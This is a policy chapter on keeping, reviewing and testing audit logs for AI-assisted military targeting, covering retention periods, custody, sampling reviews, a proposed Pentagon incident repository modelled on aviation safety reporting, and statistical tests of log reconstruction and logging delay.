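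## Keeping, reviewing and testing the records

Protecting a log from forgery achieves little if staff delete it too soon or nobody reads it. A force therefore needs rules for keeping and reviewing its records after an action, and a way to test that the records work.

### How long to keep which records

Questions about a strike can arise years later. Experts were still examining the Hawija commander's report ten and a half years after the bombing. American military prosecutors generally have five years to charge dereliction of duty but can charge murder at any time, and the Rome Statute sets no time limit for the crimes it covers. The EU normally requires civilian AI logs to be kept for six months, which would be far too short for military logs.

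Saving storage space is a weak reason to delete records. At twelve 4-kilobyte entries and ten minutes of video per target, as in the earlier example, the records for the 13,000 targets of Operation Epic Fury would take up about 620 megabytes of text and 4.9 terabytes of video, which would fit on one ordinary disk. Secrecy is a better reason, because an insider could copy the files for as long as they are kept. The records may also contain surveillance of people whom the software flagged but nobody attacked.

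A force could start from these periods and adjust them:

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries, reasons, legal advice and digests | Permanently | They are small, and questions can come decades later |
| Images and prompts that staff used, with a working copy of each model version | As long as the entries | A reviewer can't check the entries without them |
| Video of the target before, during and after the strike | At least ten years | It may be the only evidence of who was there |
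| Records of system calls | One year | Staff may discover a break-in months later |
| All other video and sensor data | 90 days | It is bulky and mostly shows places that nobody attacked |

Retention periods should run from the end of the operation, and any allegation or review should stop deletion at once. An officer outside the unit should approve each deletion, because a record with little operational value can still matter a great deal to investigators, as the Dutch video from the morning after Hawija did. The officer should also log the digests of the deleted files.

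The US Department of Defense's (2023) instruction on civilian harm already requires combatant commands, such as CENTCOM, to archive data on strikes "to the greatest extent practicable" and on a timeline that can support later investigations. It doesn't specify a number of years, so a commander still has to decide how long to keep the data.

### Who holds them and who may read them

The unit needs a working copy of the records, but the enemy may capture it and the unit's own officers may have reason to alter it. A higher command can store all the records and compare them across units, but it may itself be under investigation, as CENTCOM was after Minab. The contractor understands the software best and may run the servers, but its product may have caused the error, and its contract will eventually end.

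The logs are therefore safer with two holders than with one. The higher command can keep the full log, while an office outside the chain of command keeps an encrypted copy or at least the daily digests. The contract should require the company to supply the logs in a format that other software can read.

A company still needs some of the data to repair its product. *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), the Department of Defense's rulebook for accidents, shows how to limit that access. Contractors may see protected safety information only for a stated safety purpose and after signing a non-disclosure agreement. They must return or destroy it afterwards, and they can't see what a witness said in confidence unless they directly support the investigation. Under similar terms, an engineer fixing the closed panel in the T-0412 case would receive the inputs,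 the software version and the screen contents, but not the analyst's name.

The same rulebook describes an arrangement with Congress that dates from 1989. The chairman and the senior minority member of either armed services committee can ask for a briefing and read the protected parts of a report there. They may not keep a copy or pass the information to staff. They learn what investigators found but have nothing to compare with a later version. The daily digests would give them a way to make that comparison.

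People named in a log also have an interest in whether it is altered. An analyst who records a doubt could receive the digest of that entry as a receipt. If the file surfaced years later without the doubt, the analyst could use the receipt to show that the entry had been changed.

The system should also record whenever someone reads or copies the log. Someone who downloads hundreds of thousands of field reports, as Manning did, would then stand out while there was still time to act.

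### Every strike, a random sample or incidents only

The 2023 instruction relies mainly on incidents to trigger assessments. A command must begin an assessment when it has information that an American operation may have killed or injured civilians, and it must accept such information from outside groups and the public. Each command sets its own criteria for assessing damage to civilian buildings.

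This misses errors that nobody reports. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, describes an invented month-long operation in which drones mistake civilians for fighters when they view a local clothing pattern from a particular angle. Several platoons see this happen, but each may treat its own case as an accident. The recurring error becomes visible only when someone pools their reports. Because the software hasn't changed, a rule that requires a new review after an update would not apply. Kwik argues that new knowledge about a system should also trigger a review.

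The table compares three policies for a campaign the size of Epic Fury, with 13,000 targets in 38 days. It assumes that a reviewer needs one hour per strike.

| | Every strike | Random sample of 60 a week | Incidents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer time | 13,000 hours | About 330 hours | Depends on the number of incidents |
| Likely to find | Any fault a reviewer can recognise | Common faults | Serious harm that someone reports |
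| Likely to miss | Faults that tired reviewers skim over | Rare faults | Near misses and unreported errors |
| Shows how common a fault is | Yes | Yes, within a margin | No |

Reading every record would take 29 people working 12-hour shifts, more people than the whole cell had in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Kwik concedes that even tracking civilian harm after every attack could divert scarce aircraft and analysts from other tasks.

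Reviewing a random sample of strikes takes much less work than reviewing them all, but it can miss rare faults. If a fault affects 2 percent of strikes, a sample of 60 has a 70 percent chance of including at least one affected strike, and two such weekly samples have a combined chance of 91 percent. If the fault affects one strike in 1,000, a sample of 60 has only a 6 percent chance of including one.

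The three methods work best together. Software can check every record for missing fields and odd timestamps, while people read the random sample and the records of every incident. For each incident, they should also read the records of a few ordinary strikes from the same shift and area. At Minab, this comparison would show whether most targets carried the same alert about old data. The sample should include nominations that staff rejected and strikes they called off, so that reviewers can learn how often people caught the software's errors.

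An office outside the unit should choose the sample of records to review, and only after the strikes, so that nobody can tidy those records in advance. Reviewers should judge the decision before they learn what the strike did, because learning of deaths is known to sway them.

When a review finds a recurring error, a commander can act before engineers know the cause. In his drone case, Kwik considers it reasonable for a commander either to ground the drones or to use them only after other sensors have shown that no civilians are nearby. He would fault a commander who guessed that clothing was to blame and checked only for that.

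All of this takes staff, and the Pentagon has been losing them. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) examined a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, which included a central data platform for assessments and investigations. By February 2025 the platform was on track for first use that October. Then the department's components stopped funding it, the steering committee stopped meeting, and an official at one combatant command said the command had largely given up the staff and functions for this work by March. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had nine people left by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to an annual report from the Department of War (2026).

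The inspector general warned that the Pentagon may not be complying with a policy that federal law requires. The under secretary for policy replied that reviews were under way but did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance. Some commands have kept part of their staff, but a new requirement to log AI output would add records when fewer people are available to read them.

### The incident repository in S. 4682

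Section 6 of Mark Kelly's bill would create a central place to collect and analyse incidents involving the Pentagon's autonomous weapons and other AI. The text published by the U.S. Senate would require reports of malfunctions that affect the use of force, unintended behaviour, and failures in how people and machines work together. It also covers any case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. That clause could lead to reports of mislabelled targets that an analyst caught in time, which an ordinary strike file might never contain.

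The Pentagon would have to look for trends, send its findings to the forces and give the defence committees a classified briefing at least twice a year. The bill would also require it to model the reporting, as far as practicable, on aviation safety systems.

The best known of these is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American civil aviation regulator, started it in 1975 to encourage pilots, controllers and mechanics to report hazards and their own mistakes. The reports go to NASA rather than the FAA because people are reluctant to confess to the agency that can suspend their licence. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA returns the strip that identifies the reporter, time-stamped as a receipt, and keeps no copy. It then removes other identifying details before sharing what it has learned.

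The FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports or use them to punish anyone. It can still act if it discovers the violation in some other way. Even then it will not impose a fine or suspension if the person meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
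- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it

The armed forces have a similar system for their own aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Aviation Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment Programs (AHIRAPs)* (2017) requires them to download and analyse flight-recorder data from ordinary flights as well as crashes. Crews can also submit reports with their identities protected. A "gatekeeper" may contact the crew to ask what happened but doesn't attach their names to the analysis. Commanders may respond by ordering extra training, but they may not discipline crew members or take away their qualifications.

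This is probably the closest existing model for routine review of targeting logs. A gatekeeper could ask Analyst 2 why the panel showing the radar start time stayed closed, then report only that the screen design hides the start time.

Kelly's bill leaves much of this model up to the Pentagon. It requires reporting, which is voluntary in the civilian system, and does not ban using the reports for discipline. Its one explicit protection lets operators raise concerns about a weapon's reliability or interface "without fear of reprisal", which would not clearly cover an analyst who reports a personal mistake. The Secretary of Defense would also run the repository, whereas NASA is an outsider with no power over the reporter's career. An office outside the operational chain of command could come close to filling NASA's role if it received the reports first and removed the names.

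Even a good repository can't show how often errors happen. People choose what to report, and fewer than 20 percent of the civilian reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. A rise in reports may mean more errors or more trust in the system, and only the random sample can help show which.

### Why the protection cannot cover suspected war crimes

NASA tells people not to use its civil aviation reporting system for crimes or accidents. It forwards any such report, with the name still attached, to the FAA and to either the Justice Department (for crimes) or the accident investigators (for accidents). The system therefore mainly protects people who report near misses and minor violations.

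Military aircrews similarly lose their protection if they deliberately make a false statement or show "intentional disregard for safety", which means consciously departing from directives for any purpose other than saving the aircraft or people. An officer who skipped a required targeting check only to keep a target list on schedule would probably fall under the same exception.

After a serious accident, the armed forces run two separate investigations. In the Air Force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a safety board looks for the cause and keeps its findings confidential so that people will speak freely, while an accident board produces a public report that commanders can use for discipline. Under the Pentagon's rulebook, nobody may serve on both investigations of the same accident. Safety investigators can promise a witness confidentiality, but the promise covers only what the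 witness tells them. Legal investigators can use the same information if the witness repeats it to them.

Factual evidence goes to both boards, and so should the raw entries in a targeting log, which are evidence like data from a flight recorder. Statements people later make to a safety reviewer about those entries can be protected. If the entries themselves were protected, officers could keep a record from prosecutors by sending it to the repository.

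When safety investigators find criminal conduct that helped cause the accident, they must suspend their work, preserve the evidence and notify criminal investigators. Friendly fire always gets both kinds of investigation, so it is the nearest precedent for a mistaken strike on civilians. But under the accident rules, an event is a mishap only if its outcome was unintended. A missile that hits the building the planners chose does not fit that definition well, so targeting would need its own equivalent rules.

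The Pentagon can't promise immunity for a suspected war crime under a reporting scheme, because states have a legal duty to investigate such crimes and prosecute where the evidence supports it. A commander who left such a report with the safety staff could also become liable under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. Immunity would also be less fair than in aviation, where pilots share the danger with their passengers and have their own reasons to want honest reports. The people under a mistaken strike have no part in the scheme and never agreed to give up punishment in exchange for learning.

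Someone reporting an error often can't tell how a lawyer will classify it. A similar programme for airlines has the same problem, and the FAA notes that a report loses its protection from public disclosure if reviewers later decide that it falls under an exclusion. A force can reduce the uncertainty by publishing the exclusions with examples. A lawyer outside the command should screen each report soon after it arrives and tell the reporter the result before anyone asks further questions. Some people will stay silent anyway, which harms safety and is one reason to rely on automatic entries that don't depend on people admitting errors.

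### The reconstruction test

A force can test a log by giving it to people who were not there. The test works best after an exercise, where observers know what really happened. Reviewers receive the log for each case and nothing else, and answer the same questions every time:

1. Did software or a person first propose the target?
2. Which inputs did the software use, and how old were they?
3. What did each person's screen show, including warnings?
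4. Who checked, advised and approved, and how long did each of them have?
5. Did anyone change a proposal, reject one or raise a doubt, and why?
6. Which order and limits applied?
7. What did the weapon hit, and could anyone have stopped it in time?

Each answer is right, wrong or "the log doesn't show this". A wrong answer is the worst, because the reviewer may not look any further. The three-line version of the T-0412 record would have led to a wrong answer, because it made a mistaken confirmation look careful. The organisers must decide beforehand what counts as a failed case, for example one wrong answer or two missing ones. They should also set a time limit, because a log that takes a month to decipher is of little use during a campaign.

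Suppose reviewers test 60 random cases and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p) to the power of 60. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If a force tests 60 records and none fails, it can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 5 percent of all its records would fail. If one of the 60 fails, that limit rises to nearly 8 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent requires testing 299 records without a failure.

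The result holds only for the kind of operation that produced the cases. Sixty strikes from one quiet night show little about a week of jamming, and the same careful analyst may have worked on all of them. In a real campaign, the organisers should also draw cases from a list that the logging system didn't create, such as the count of weapons fired. Otherwise a strike that left no log could never enter the sample.

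### The delay test

Commanders also need to know how much of a burden the entries are. In the simplest fair test, each team works through pairs of matched cases, logging one case in each pair but not the other. Half of the pairs should start with the logged case so that practice and fatigue don't favour either condition. The two cases in a pair need to be equally difficult but not identical, since a team would remember the answer.

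Automatic time stamps should run in both conditions, because the organisers need them to measure the difference. That difference is the delay that the human entries add. Engineers can measure the delay from automatic capture separately, without involving any staff.

The number of pairs depends on how small a delay matters and how much the paired differences vary:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

Here d is the delay that the test should be able to detect, and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a delay of size d if it exists. For a delay of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 20 seconds:

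n = (2.80 × 20 / 5)² = 11.2² ≈ 126 pairs

At 15 minutes a case, 126 pairs take 63 hours, or about ten and a half hours for each of six teams. Detecting a delay of 10 seconds would require only 32 pairs, while detecting one of 2 seconds would require 784. The 20-second figure is an assumption, so a small trial should come first. If the real figure were 40 seconds, the test would need four times as many pairs. Because pairs from the same team resemble each other, there is reason to use more teams with fewer pairs each.

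A test that is too small can mislead commanders, whichever result they want. With 20 pairs, the margin of error is about 9 seconds each way, so a finding of "no significant delay" could miss a delay long enough to lose a fleeting target. The average can also obscure such a delay, so the organisers should report the slowest cases separately and run some of the test with targets arriving faster than the team can clear them. They should also plant wrong labels and count how many each side catches, because a log entry that takes ten seconds may be worth the delay if it makes people recheck the label.

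Some existing and proposed programmes come close to these tests. The published comparison from the Scarlet Dragon exercises looked at how many people a targeting cell needs, and a force could extend it to measure what logging adds. Kelly's bill would make the head of operational testing publish standards for AI in autonomous weapons within 18 months, with benchmarks for reliability, robustness, security and how well people and machines perform together. The benchmark for joint performance could include logging delay, but the bill doesn't mention it, and none of the four clearly covers reconstruction from a log. The bill would also bring autonomous systems into exercises at the Army's large training centres and require training with degraded communications. Those exercises would suit both tests.

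Standards would still need enforcement. Pentagon AI projects don't always follow the department's existing guidelines, according to a GAO report covered by Eisner (2026), *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

### Signs of a failing audit trail

A system can pass both tests in an exercise and then get worse as staff change and more people take shortcuts. Most signs of this decline appear in the log, and software can search for them every day.

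| Sign | What to measure | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Identical reasons pasted in | Share of approvals with the same code or text, by officer and shift | Many similar targets under one order |
| Entries made late | Time between an event and its entry; clusters at the end of a shift | A lost link or a faulty clock |
| Gaps around bad outcomes | Missing records in strikes with alleged civilian harm, compared with others | Heavy fighting that damaged equipment |
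| Records nobody reads | Openings by people outside the cell; changes that followed | A quiet period with little to review |

Reviewers who find the same reason repeated across many approvals should talk to the officers involved before accusing anyone. If one officer uses "smallest blast" for 95 percent of approvals and colleagues on the same targets use it for 40 percent, the officer may be clicking the first item on the menu. If everyone uses it, the menu probably needs better options. Late entries are harmless when staff label them as late, but it is worrying when an entry carries the time of the event and was actually saved hours later, perhaps after news of the result.

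Missing records are most worrying when they cluster around bad outcomes, and a force can check whether chance explains the pattern. Suppose 2 percent of ordinary strikes lack video, but 5 of the 20 strikes with alleged civilian deaths do. If the gaps were random, five or more would occur in about one of every 26,000 groups of 20 strikes. Someone may have deleted the video, but intense combat could also explain the gaps, because it can both kill civilians and destroy recorders. Investigators should compare the 20 strikes with others from the same hours and places. If the other strikes have video, someone outside the unit needs to secure the remaining files immediately.

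Not reading the records is the easiest failure to overlook, since every entry may be complete and on time. Commanders also have a legal incentive not to read them. Kwik notes that a decision-maker who didn't know of a risk can't have had the intent a crime requires, but that it would be unreasonable to keep using a system once its pattern of errors is known. The "should have known" test for commanders weakens that incentive only where subordinates have committed crimes. A superior can counter it by ordering regular reviews and asking each month how many records people outside the cell opened, and which screens, orders or software versions changed as a result.
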